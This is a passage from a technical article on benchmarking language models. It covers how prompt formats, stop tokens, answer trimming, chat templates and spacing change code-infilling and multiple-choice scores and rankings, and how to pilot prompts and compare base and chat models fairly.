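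On SAFIM, search-and-replace did not consistently help most with long answers, as it should if compounding were the main cause. DeepSeek-V3 gained 9.6 points on blocks of statements but 16.5 on control expressions, which are usually shorter. GPT-4.1 gained more on blocks (15.4 points) than on control expressions (8.8 points).

A simpler explanation is that copying the surrounding code shows where the answer begins and ends. When the condition of an `if` statement is missing, a chat model may well write the whole statement, and pasting that into the gap produces a broken line. In a search-and-replace reply, the whole statement is correct because the scoring program removes the parts that were already there. The gains from repetition in Chi and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, since their prompts didn't use an edit format. The large effect of trimming on the Qwen chat model's score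 also fits.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a request that makes the model repeat the code on either side, or one with worked examples. In their tests, search-and-replace usually beat three similar plain requests, but stronger written prompts might remove much of that advantage. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because they proposed this version of the format and several of them work at Alibaba, which uses it in its Qwen3-Coder models. The extra tries they gave written instructions are evidence against bias, but they wrote all the prompts themselves and don't report how many drafts of each they tried. An independent comparison would give each format the same number of drafts and include the repetition method.

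### Piloting a prompt

Evaluators can find many of these faults before the main run by trying a prompt on a few dozen practice problems that don't count toward the final score. Fifty is a reasonable number because if a model makes some formatting mistake in 5% of its replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 replies is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The practice problems should include every kind of gap in the benchmark.

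The evaluator should start by reading the full, unedited text of the failed replies alongside the code that the scoring program extracted. Pass rates alone can be misleading. Chi and colleagues found that the vast majority of errors with ordinary prompts came from formatting or duplicated code rather than faulty logic. In one case, GPT-4o mini apparently repeated the condition `balance < 0:`, which was already in the suffix, and broke a program that may otherwise have been correct.

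The next step is to separate format errors from wrong code. The evaluator can repair the form of each failed reply by hand without changing its logic, for example by deleting explanations and repeated lines, correcting the indentation, or taking the new code out of a malformed edit, and then run the tests again. If the repaired answer passes, the failure was a format error; if it still fails, the code itself is probably wrong. This test handles replies that have both surplus text and a mistake, which are hard to classify by reading alone. Ideally, two people should make the repairs independently without knowing which model wrote each reply, since an evaluator can easily fix too much for a model they favor. When two researchers in Chang and colleagues' study sorted failures by type, their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

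Simple automatic checks can then look for the same errors in a larger set of replies. Chang and colleagues flagged replies that contained phrases typical of explanations, such as "the following" or "in summary", or at least eight words with hardly any code punctuation. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on infilling, these checks flagged 2.7% of all replies but 25% of the failed ones. The phrase list needs adapting to the programming language because it includes words such as "this", which is a keyword in Java, C++ and C#.

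Each revision of the prompt should address an error that the evaluator has seen. If the model adds explanations, the evaluator can forbid them in the prompt. If the model repeats the suffix, the evaluator can ask it to repeat some code on both sides, and can then remove the overlap from the output. Stating a rule more forcefully may not help when the model already ignores it. For example, the search-and-replace prompt for Gemini already included an explicit rule that the search passage must contain the marker, so a worked example or a different format would be a better next attempt. Revisions shouldn't add hints about the solutions, since that would change the task.

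The evaluator should fix the number of prompt attempts in advance, say five for every model, and count a change of format as an attempt. With a base model, the attempts can vary the order of the prefix and suffix, the treatment of whitespace and the stopping rule. A pilot of 50 problems is too small to choose between two prompts with similar scores, because at a pass rate of 50% the standard error of the difference is about ten percentage points if the errors in the two scores are independent. When several prompts have few format errors, the evaluator can choose between them on a larger set of practice problems.

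If format errors remain after the last attempt, the evaluator should keep the best prompt found so far and report the rate of format errors next to the model's score. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish a model that writes wrong code for 30% of the problems from one that writes wrong code for 10% and can't keep to the format on another 20%.

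## Stopping, trimming and extracting the answer

Two models with equally good prompts can write equally good code yet score differently because of how the software handles their output. After filling the gap, a base model often continues into the suffix or starts a new function. A chat model is more likely to add an explanation, put its answer in a Markdown code block or repeat lines that are already in the file. Chat models can also run on, as the DeepSeek-Coder chat models did when Chang and colleagues gave them FIM tokens. A scoring program that corrects only one of these habits favors the models that have it.

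### Isolating the missing code

The software ends the output when the model produces a stop token. A FIM-trained base model normally finishes with the end-of-text token, and a chat model with the token that closes its turn. If the evaluator sets only one of these for both models, the model that uses the other token may keep writing until it reaches the output limit. Each model therefore needs its own list of stop tokens. The list should also include the FIM tokens, since a model that starts a new prefix has finished its answer. Using ordinary text as a stop signal is riskier. For example, stopping at the first blank line cuts short any answer that contains one.

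A first-line cut keeps only the first line of code. The version that Ahmad and colleagues used for single-line gaps skips blank lines and comments, then keeps the next line. For longer gaps, it keeps as many lines of code as the reference answer has. This helps a base model that writes the right line and then repeats the return statement, but it fails correct answers that are longer than the reference. In `mean_above`, a model could write:

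```
    large = [v for v in values if v > floor]
    kept = large
```

The function works with both lines, but cutting after the first line leaves `kept` undefined. Gong and colleagues point out that this cut also breaks a single expression that spans several lines.

For chat models, the extraction program usually looks for a code block and keeps its contents. If the reply has two blocks, the first may only quote the prefix. If it has none, the program may return nothing, or the whole reply with its explanations. A reply that reaches the output limit before closing the block can also produce an empty answer. If the program strips spaces from the start of the block, the first line loses its indentation. The evaluator should decide before the main run how to treat each case, then count how often each one happens.

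Overlap removal deletes context that the model repeats in its answer. Ahmad and colleagues' program finds the longest piece of text that both ends the prefix and begins the answer, and deletes it from the answer. It does the same with text that both ends the answer and begins the suffix. This can delete correct code, because a match of one character is enough. For example, if the model has to fill in `kept)` in the line `return round(sum(kept))`, the correct answer ends with a closing parenthesis and the suffix begins with one. The program removes the parenthesis from the answer, which leaves a syntax error.

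In a search-and-replace reply, the new code is inside a copied passage, so the answer has to be extracted by removing the copied text. Zhang and colleagues' published program splits the search passage at the gap marker. It then removes the text before the marker from the start of the replacement and the text after the marker from the end, which leaves the answer. If the search passage has no marker, the program removes whatever text the search passage and the replacement share at the start and end.

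This depends on exact copying. If the model changes one space in the lines before the gap, the start of the replacement no longer matches, and the program normally leaves all those lines in the answer, so they appear twice in the file. Indentation can go wrong even when the copy is perfect. In `mean_above`, the four spaces before the marker count as copied text, so the program returns `kept = ...` without them. That is correct if the answer replaces the marker, but pasting it at the start of an empty line breaks the function. When scoring uses tests, applying the model's edit directly to the file avoids both problems.

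### How SAFIM trims an answer

Gong and colleagues replaced fixed cuts with syntax-aware trimming, which uses the program's syntax tree, a representation of how its statements and expressions nest inside one another. Here is a version of `mean_above` with a loop, in which the body of the `if` statement is missing:

```
def mean_above(values, floor):
    total = count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > floor:
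(gap)
    return total / count
```

A base model might write the right two lines and then continue:

```
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count

def median_above(values, floor):
```

For a block of statements, the trimming program puts the output into the file and checks two conditions. The output must form one block in the syntax tree, and the rest of the file must keep its original nesting, which Python shows by indentation and the other three languages by braces. If either condition fails, the program deletes the last line of the output and checks again. In this example it goes through these steps:

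1. The full output fails because it begins inside the `if` statement and ends in another function. (The file would still parse, with the original return line as the body of `median_above`, so checking for syntax errors alone wouldn't be enough.)
2. The program deletes the header of `median_above` and then the blank line. The output still fails because its return statement is outside the `if` block.
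3. The program deletes the return statement. The remaining two lines form one block and the rest of the file is unchanged, so the program keeps them.

For a control expression or a library call, the program instead starts with an empty string and adds the model's output one character at a time until the text forms a valid expression and the rest of the file keeps its structure. If the missing piece is the condition of the `if` statement and the model writes `v > floor: total += v`, the extracted answer should be `v > floor`.

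Taken literally, this rule would stop too early, because `v` alone is already a valid condition. The actual program can't work that way, since DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 71.1% on control expressions. Ahmad and colleagues, who scored their models with the released program, describe its rules differently, with blocks cut to a single line. Evaluators should use the released program instead of rebuilding it from either description.

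Deleting whole lines can also remove correct code. If a Java answer ends with `count++; }` and the brace is extra, the program deletes the whole line, including the increment. The program also trims only the end of an answer, so it doesn't fix answers that begin by repeating the prefix.

### What trimming did to the 2024 rankings

Gong and colleagues scored eight models on SAFIM's blocks with and without trimming. They also counted the programs that couldn't run because of a syntax or compilation error, including those where trimming left an empty answer. All figures are percentages of the problems.

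| Model | Passed, untrimmed | Passed, trimmed | Didn't run, untrimmed | Didn't run, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 22.9 |
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 17.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 21.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 16.4 | 41.4 | 64.6 | 10.9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1.0 | 38.5 | 94.5 | 14.7 |
| StarCoder | 42.7 | 44.1 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
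| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 59.7 | 60.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

These models are outdated, but they show how much trimming can change scores. CodeGen has no way to mark the end of an answer, so it solved nothing without trimming. InCoder-6B led CodeLlama-13B by five points before trimming and trailed it by 16 afterwards. Gong and colleagues attribute this reversal to training, because InCoder learned only to fill gaps, while CodeLlama learned mostly to continue text and often wrote unwanted code after the answer.

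The untrimmed scores may be a little unfair to CodeLlama. The experiment used the prompt that gave each model its best trimmed score, and another prompt might have made CodeLlama stop more reliably. An evaluator comparing untrimmed scores should also choose the prompts by untrimmed score.

GPT-4 gained only 0.4 points from trimming, and 22.9% of its programs still didn't run afterwards, the highest share of any model in the table. Some of its answers may have had faults at the beginning, such as a repeated prefix or lost indentation, which trimming can't repair. A trimming program designed for base models that keep writing past the answer can therefore disadvantage a chat model, even though it treats every output alike.

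### The case against trimming

The main objection to trimming is that it relies on hints about the answer that are unavailable in real use. SAFIM's program uses the type of the missing piece (block or expression) and compares the result with the syntax tree of the original, complete file. A programming tool has neither, because its user hasn't written the missing code yet. If the model keeps generating past the missing piece, the user may see a duplicated return statement or half of an unwanted function, while the benchmark records a success.

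Gong and colleagues think their method could be useful in real tools, since it requires no extra model computation. A tool could check that a suggestion leaves the file free of syntax errors, or remove text that overlaps with the prefix and suffix. But it would have to infer what kind of code the user wants, so it might not trim as well as the benchmark does.

Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder to test whether models could do without trimming. They had another language model choose the gaps for the training examples. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval Infilling, with the raw score before the arrow and the post-processed score after it. Post-processing cuts whole-line answers to the number of lines in the reference and removes overlap from random-span answers.

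| Model | Single line | Several lines | Random span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat, as released | 47.1 → 53.3 | 22.4 → 24.3 | 0.9 → 12.4 |
| 7B chat, fine-tuned | 91.6 → 88.7 | 67.4 → 61.0 | 34.2 → 43.0 |
| 32B chat, as released | 74.7 → 77.0 | 47.7 → 56.9 | 5.9 → 22.7 |
| 32B chat, fine-tuned | 94.8 → 91.4 | 76.5 → 68.7 | 37.6 → 48.0 |
| 32B base, fine-tuned | 93.9 → 89.7 | 75.3 → 66.8 | 36.6 → 47.9 |

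After fine-tuning, cutting the answers made the scores on whole lines worse because it could remove part of a correct answer. In one example, the reference answer is a line that starts a loop over the digits of a number. The fine-tuned 7B model wrote a correct five-line answer that removed any minus sign and then started the loop, but the cut kept only `if num < 0:`.

On random spans, however, removing overlap still added about ten points for the fine-tuned 32B models, because they often repeated text when a gap began or ended partway through a line. The SAFIM results fit this explanation. Trimming left the fine-tuned 32B chat model's score unchanged at 31.6 on blocks, which are whole lines, but raised it from 36.7 to 41.7 on control expressions.

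The study therefore answers only part of the objection. It shows that these models can learn to stop, and that trimming whole lines then does more harm than good. But the training examples included SAFIM's three categories (algorithmic blocks, control expressions and library calls) as well as random spans. The models may have learned from these examples some of what the scoring program had supplied about where an answer should end, and they might stop less reliably at other kinds of gap. The study also doesn't include base models prompted with FIM tokens, so it can't establish how much trimming they need.

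### Reporting both scores

An evaluator should report a raw score and a trimmed score for every model. The raw score is the share of problems the model solves when a program pastes its answer into the file unchanged. For a chat model, the program should first extract the answer from the code block or edit format that the prompt asked for, since any real tool would do that. The trimmed score is the share the model solves when the scoring program decides where the answer ends. This score comes closer to measuring whether the model can work out the missing code, but it depends on how well the trimming works.

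The two scores can lead to different choices. Among the models of 2024, InCoder-6B would have been better than CodeLlama-13B for a tool that pasted answers unchanged, but CodeLlama-13B would have been much better for a tool that could trim as well as SAFIM's program. If a product has its own trimming, the evaluator should also run the outputs through it and report the result.

The trimmed score minus the untrimmed score is the share of answers that trimming fixed minus the share it broke. These can cancel out, so the evaluator should count them separately. On the 1,033 single-line gaps, for example, the fine-tuned 32B chat model's drop of 3.4 points means trimming broke about 35 more answers than it fixed. Any answer that passes untrimmed but fails trimmed shows a fault in the scoring and is worth reading.

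Comparing raw and trimmed scores helps explain a gap between a base model and its chat version. If the chat model trails on raw scores but catches up after trimming, it probably has trouble stopping rather than trouble with the code. If it still trails, the evaluator should check for faults that trimming can't fix before concluding that post-training damaged the model's ability.

### An anomaly on ExecRepoBench

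The base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks, which makes them a good case for practising how to diagnose output problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SAFIM, the base model, prompted with FIM tokens, beat the chat version, prompted with written instructions, by more than 30 points. On ExecRepoBench, with the same kinds of prompt, the base model scored 25.7 and the chat version 43.6.

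*ExecRepoBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took 1,164 gaps from 50 Python repositories and scored the answers by running each repository's tests. The Qwen base models' scores in the later paper match those in *ExecRepoBench* to the decimal at all six sizes. The two papers share several researchers, so the later one may have reused the earlier scores. If so, the base and chat models may have been tested with different set-ups.

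The base model may well have run past the gap without its output being trimmed, but the descriptions of the benchmark don't give enough detail to confirm this. *ExecRepoBench* specifies greedy decoding and describes running the tests on the prefix, answer and suffix joined together, but gives no stop tokens, output limit or trimming rule. *Executable Code Completion Evaluation with Code Large Language Models*, an earlier account on the benchmark's project page, adds only that the input was cut to 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues give an output limit of 256 tokens, but no trimming rule for base models.

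The edit similarity scores are better evidence. The base model averaged 25.8% on ExecRepoBench and 86.8% on CrossCodeEval. When an output is much longer than the reference, edit similarity is roughly the reference's length divided by the output's. This holds even if the answer is wrong, because the characters of a short reference usually appear in order somewhere in a long output. We can therefore predict the score of a model that always writes 256 tokens and compare it with the published scores.

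| Kind of gap | Average reference (tokens) | Predicted similarity (%) | CodeLlama-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random span | 7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Single line | 15 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 32.5 |
| Several lines | 40 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| Expression | 13 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 21.2 |
| Statement | 9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 26.1 |
| Function | 33 | 12.9 | 17.3 | 33.0 |

CodeLlama's scores are close to the prediction for every kind of gap, which suggests that it nearly always kept generating until it reached a limit of about this size. The Qwen model seems to have done the same on random spans but stopped sooner on many of the others. The calculation is rough because it uses average lengths and assumes the usual definition of edit similarity. Still, CodeLlama's scores would be very unlikely to match the prediction this closely if its outputs had been short.

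Run-on output doesn't explain why the base models still passed about a quarter of the tests. They may have passed because many tests didn't depend on the missing code. In the same results, Granite-Coder-8B has an edit similarity of 0.0% on random spans, single lines, statements and functions, which is what empty answers would get. Yet it passed 58.8% of the single-line gaps and about 25% of the four kinds together. The Qwen base model passed about 24% of the same gaps. If Granite's answers were empty, the tests it passed didn't need the missing code, though Yang and colleagues present its result as a reason to trust tests over text comparison. SAFIM excludes such gaps from its blocks and control expressions, while *ExecRepoBench* describes no similar check.

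A floor of this kind would also explain why the largest Qwen base model did hardly better than the smallest. CodeLlama shows the same pattern, scoring 22.7 with 7 billion parameters and 24.9 with 70 billion. All these models may have scored little more than an empty answer would. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on completion tasks scored 44.2, with an edit similarity of 72.1%, so models that stop in the right place can score well above the floor.

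The most likely explanation is therefore that the base model's outputs were too long and nobody trimmed them, but this is unconfirmed. Granite-Coder-8B's zeros could also be a mistake, since the results appear to contain at least one copying error. The rows for Granite-Coder-3B and the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder are identical in all 14 scores. A faulty FIM-token prompt could also have produced long, irrelevant outputs.

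An evaluator with access to the models could settle this quickly. They would first score an empty answer on every gap to find the true floor, then rerun the base model, count the outputs that reach the limit, and score them with and without trimming. If trimming raises the base model's score to the chat model's or higher, stopping was the problem. If the score hardly changes, the evaluator should check the FIM-token prompt and the code from other files that it includes. Until someone runs these checks, the 18-point lead isn't good evidence that the chat model is better at filling gaps in real repositories.

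## Chat templates and plain text in question-answering benchmarks

Ordinary question-answering benchmarks have the same problem as gap filling. A base model normally gets text to continue, while a chat model gets a question inside its chat template. Even when the answer is a single letter, the template and the surrounding layout can change a model's score by tens of points.

### One question in several formats

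Suppose a benchmark asks which planet is closest to the Sun, and the evaluator puts one solved example before the question. The plain-text prompt is:

```
Which gas makes up most of the air?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer: B

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The prompt ends where the answer letter should go, so a base model will usually supply one. For a chat model, the evaluator has to decide which parts of this layout to change. Many researchers run benchmarks with the open-source LM Evaluation Harness, whose *Chat Templates* and *Task Configuration Reference* describe the setting for each decision.

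| Choice | Plain text | Template on | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role markers | None | Around every message | `apply_chat_template` |
| Solved examples | One block, with a blank line between examples | Earlier turns of the conversation, or one block | `fewshot_as_multiturn` |
| System message | None by default | None by default | `system_instruction` |
| Supplied start to the answer | At the end of the prompt | After the marker that opens the reply | `gen_prefix` |
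| Text between question and answer | One space | Nothing | `target_delimiter` |

The chat template is off by default, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *entry points*, so an evaluator who changes nothing will test a chat model on plain text. Turning it on makes the solved example an earlier exchange, with the question as the user's message and "B" as the reply. The word "Answer:" stays in the user's message, so a marker separates it from the letter, and the space before the letter disappears. To measure the effect of the template alone, the evaluator should first keep the examples in one block inside a single message, then try separate turns in another run.

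A system message might tell a chat model to reply with only the letter. A base model can get the same sentence at the top of its plain text, as in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026). Some templates add a default system message, so a chat model may get one even when the setting is left empty.

When the prompt supplies the start of the reply, such as "The answer is:", a chat model is in nearly the same position as a base model, because it has to continue a sentence instead of starting a reply. The chat template must then leave that reply open instead of starting a second one. The *lm base class* in LM Evaluation Harness has an option for this.

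A plain-text prompt can also lack a token the model needs. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate output until the researchers added the start-of-text token, which their evaluation program had left out. Many templates include this token, so omitting it from the plain-text prompt could make the template look helpful when the prompt was faulty.

### How much the template changes scores

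Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested six chat models on mathematics questions with a limit of 50 tokens per reply. On 200 questions, they gave each model the same text with and without its template, including a solved example in the same message as the question. On 10,000 questions, they used the template with a shorter request and no example, and compared results with and without supplying the start of the reply. The table gives accuracy in percent.

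| Chat model | Plain text (200) | Template (200) | Template, no supplied start (10,000) | Template, supplied start (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 5.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 31.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 19.3 |

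In the first test, the chat template lowered all six scores and changed the ranking, with Qwen3-32B dropping from second place to last. Two of the drops are too small to mean much. Out of 200 questions, Qwen3-8B answered one fewer correctly and Qwen2.5-3B answered four fewer.

Qwen3-32B's score of 1% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The scoring program counts only answers inside a designated box, and a model that begins by explaining its work can use up 50 tokens before it reaches the boxed answer. When the researchers kept the template but put the solved example in a separate turn, with slightly different wording, the same model scored 51.4% on the 10,000 questions. This was its best result with any prompt, compared with 34.8% in plain text.

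The supplied start also changed the ranking, although the template and request stayed the same. Qwen3-32B overtook Qwen2.5-7B for first place, and Qwen3-8B rose from fifth to third. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies with no box fell from 91% to zero when the start was supplied. The template's effect in this study therefore depends heavily on the short output limit and on what else is in the prompt. The study tested no base models, so it can't show how the template affects the gap between base and chat versions.

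Other studies found that templates help, or that their effect varies by task. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that native templates raised the validity scores of three chat models on a résumé-screening task: Llama-3.1-8B from 0.622 to 0.781, Llama-3.2-3B from 0.321 to 0.551, and Gemma-2-2B from 0.287 to 0.576. Gemma-2-2B therefore moved ahead of Llama-3.2-3B. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own template with a plain instruction format. The model scored lower with the template on one set of tasks (0.21 against 0.31), especially those that needed structured output, but about the same on another (0.35 against 0.34). Because this comparison covers only one model, it can't show a change in ranking.

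### Answer probability or generated text

The evaluator can score the planet question in two ways. They can compute the probability that each answer letter comes next and take the most probable one as the model's answer, or let the model write a reply and extract the letter from it.

Probability scoring avoids most extraction problems, but it can hide the fact that a prompt doesn't work. Suppose the correct answer is C, and a chat model gives "The" a 95% probability of starting its reply, "C" 3%, and the other letters 2% combined. Probability scoring marks the model correct, although it would rarely reply with a letter. Evaluators should therefore report the total probability of the listed answers alongside accuracy.

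Probability scoring also needs access that companies often don't provide. LM Evaluation Harness supports it only through interfaces that accept raw text, not through those that accept a list of chat messages. If a closed chat model can be scored only by its replies, it is safer to score the base model by its generated text too, because scoring the base model by probability would add another difference to the comparison.

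Bondielli and colleagues compared prompting with a test based on perplexity. They used a language model to turn every option in about 89,000 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets into a statement, such as "The planet closest to the Sun is Mercury". They then computed each tested model's perplexity on each statement alone and counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as that model's choice. For prompting, they asked the chat models a direct question, inside the chat template where one existed, and gave the base models a sentence to complete.

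Across 95 base and chat models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, statement ranking accuracy improved slowly with size and differed little between base and chat models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size, and prompting beat statement ranking at smaller sizes for chat models than for base models. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how well a model turns what it has learned into an answer. The results fit that view, but base and chat models received different prompts, so some of the chat models' advantage may come from the prompts.

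The usual letter-probability method gave results more like those from prompting. In a control experiment with 51 models, where base and chat models had the same prompt wording, scores from the two methods improved with model size at rates that didn't differ significantly. But the correlation between the scores was only 0.54, so a model that scores well by one method may score less well by the other. The study compares trends with size and doesn't report whether individual models change rank.

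Perplexity is riskier for comparing different models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) and the study that fine-tuned every model before testing both found that perplexity agreed with benchmark ranks better for base models than for chat models.

### The space before the letter

The plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:", and in ordinary writing a space and then a letter would come next. Most tokenizers have one token for "C" and another for a space followed by "C". The evaluator has to score the token that includes the space if the prompt ends with the colon, and the plain "C" token if the prompt already ends with the space.

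*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models with the space joined to the answer letter and with the space separate. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, every model scored higher with the joined space, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The largest gain in the study was 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on another benchmark. The top of the MMLU ranking also changed, though the two leading models were close to a tie in both cases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with a separate space and trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with a joined one.

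The results include four models in both base and chat versions:

| Model | Base, separate space | Chat, separate space | Base, joined space | Chat, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 67.28 | 63.93 | 68.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | 82.31 | 76.64 | 82.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.43 | 57.95 | 57.77 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 59.70 | 60.28 | 60.05 |

For three of the four models, joining the space helped the base version more than the chat version. Gemma's chat version leads its base version by 1.2 points with a separate space but trails it by 0.2 with a joined one, so an evaluator who used only the separate space could have reported a small benefit from post-training that was due only to the spacing.

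The study recommends treating the space and the answer letter as one token. That suits plain text, but in a chat template the letter often comes straight after a marker, with no space. The evaluator should check which token the model normally produces there and score that one. A stray space can also spoil generated answers. Bondielli and colleagues found that when the prompt had a space after the colon, several base models often ended their output without answering, while chat models still answered.

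### The character between examples

A prompt with several solved examples in one block needs a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. They used the chat template but put all the examples and the question in one user message.

The gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU was 18.3 points for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the models in first place by choosing the separator. Using a larger model didn't reduce the gap on a benchmark of common-sense questions, where it was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version.

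These ranges exaggerate the risk in a typical evaluation, because they compare the best and worst of 30 separators, some of which few people would use. GPT-4o, for example, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark, but its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A line break was among the best separators, and naming the separator in the prompt made the models less sensitive to the choice.

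When each example has its own turn, the chat template's markers separate the examples, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a separator. A base model with a plain-text prompt still needs one. The study tested only chat models, so it doesn't show how sensitive base models are to the separator. A blank line, the harness's default, is a sensible choice as long as the evaluator reports it.

### Removing the template or adding it

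Many studies follow the native-prompt policy, including *When are likely answers right?* (2026). But researchers who want identical inputs have gone in both directions.

*LLM DNA*, a 2025 study, summarizes each model's behavior as a list of numbers and uses the lists to predict which models are related. It removes the templates from chat models, which raised its accuracy by 1% to 3%, and the researchers argue that this makes the comparison fairer. Removing templates suits their purpose, because a chat model probably behaves more like its base model in plain text, which makes their relationship easier to detect. For the same reason, it is a poor way to find out what post-training changed for users, who nearly always interact with the model through a template.

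In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply chat templates to base models as well as chat models, and supply the start of the answer on mathematics problems. They compare each model with and without a new method, so any handicap from the template affects both sides. The same scores should not be used to compare the base and chat models. On one set of school mathematics problems, the chat version of LLaDA-8B without the new method led the base version by 51 points when replies could have 128 tokens, but by only 15 when they could have 256.

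*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) also uses one template for "base" and trained models, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The choice is easy to defend in this case because instruction tuning had already trained the "base" models on the template. A true base model might score lower just because it hadn't been trained on the template.

Removing the template is therefore reasonable for studying how post-training changed a model's predictions on ordinary text. Adding it is reasonable when the base model can already handle the format, or when the study compares two treatments of the same model. Neither choice is enough to show how much of the gap between a base model and its chat version comes from training.

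### Separating training from format

A two-by-two test can separate the two effects by running both models in both formats. Write B for the base model's score and C for the chat model's, with p for plain text and t for the template. The usual comparison, with each model in its own format, then splits into two parts:

C_t − B_p = (C_p − B_p) + (C_t − C_p)

The first part is the effect of training, measured in plain text. The second is the effect of the template on the chat model. The same gap also splits another way:

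C_t − B_p = (C_t − B_t) + (B_t − B_p)

This estimate of the training effect uses the template runs. If it differs from the other estimate, the benefit of training depends on the prompt format, and the evaluator should report both.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, ran all four combinations for Qwen2.5 models. The test had 5,120 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair better than the other. The score was the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the better reply a higher average log probability per token. The models didn't have to answer any questions, but the arithmetic is the same.

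| Size | Base, plain | Base, template | Chat, plain | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.48 | 61.46 | 62.50 | 63.50 |
| 1.5B | 66.52 | 66.82 | 67.15 | 68.34 |
| 3B | 69.28 | 68.89 | 72.32 | 77.17 |
| 7B | 72.62 | 73.24 | 77.05 | 77.83 |

At 7 billion parameters, the usual comparison gives the chat model a lead of 5.2 points. The estimated effect of training is 4.4 points in plain text and 4.6 in the template, so the format hardly affects the estimate at this size. At 3 billion, the lead is 7.9 points, but the estimated effect of training is 3.0 in plain text and 8.3 in the template. The chat model beats the base model of the same size in both formats at every size, but the ranking across sizes depends on the format. The 3B chat model is 0.3 points behind the 7B base model in plain text and 3.9 ahead when both use the template.

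The direction of the result also held in a much larger test. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and chat models to predict about 10,000 human decisions in games with several rounds. The base model predicted better in 91% of the valid comparisons when each model had its own format, 83% when both had plain text, and 84% when both had the chat model's template. The researchers conclude that the advantage comes from the models' weights and not from the prompt format. That is right about which kind of model predicts better, but giving each model its own format made the base models' lead look larger than it was in either shared format.

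The researchers also began the answer for both models in each pair, using an unfinished line of structured data that lacked only the decision. When they replaced this line with looser wording, the base models' total probability for the listed decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. A two-by-two test can't correct for a prompt that fails in this way, so the evaluator should check that each combination of model and prompt produces valid answers before comparing scores.

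In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how often eight pairs of base and chat models added disclaimers about being an AI when asked about themselves. The rate was 12% for base models in plain text, 36% for chat models in plain text and 53% for chat models in the template. Training accounts for 24 points of the difference and the template for 17. But the study didn't test base models in the template, so we can't tell whether the template alone would have produced some of the disclaimers.

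The evaluator should use the chat version's template for both models, because the base version may not have one. The question, the examples and any supplied start to the answer should be the same in all four runs. The extra runs often take little compute. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on short factual questions with and without a template, and each condition took about three and a half hours on one or two GPUs.

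## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of prompt

A ranking of models can change because the prompt changed, or because the benchmark happened to contain problems that suited one model. Different statistics detect these two causes, so an evaluator needs both kinds before trusting a model's lead.

### Spread, rank correlation and the paired test

A model's spread across prompts is how much its score varies when only the prompt changes. The simplest measure is the range, the best score minus the worst. The standard deviation is better when models were tested with different numbers of prompts, because the range tends to grow as prompts are added. In Zhang and colleagues' SAFIM results, Claude 4 Sonnet's score differs by 2.4 points between written instructions and search-and-replace, while o3-mini's differs by 33.9.

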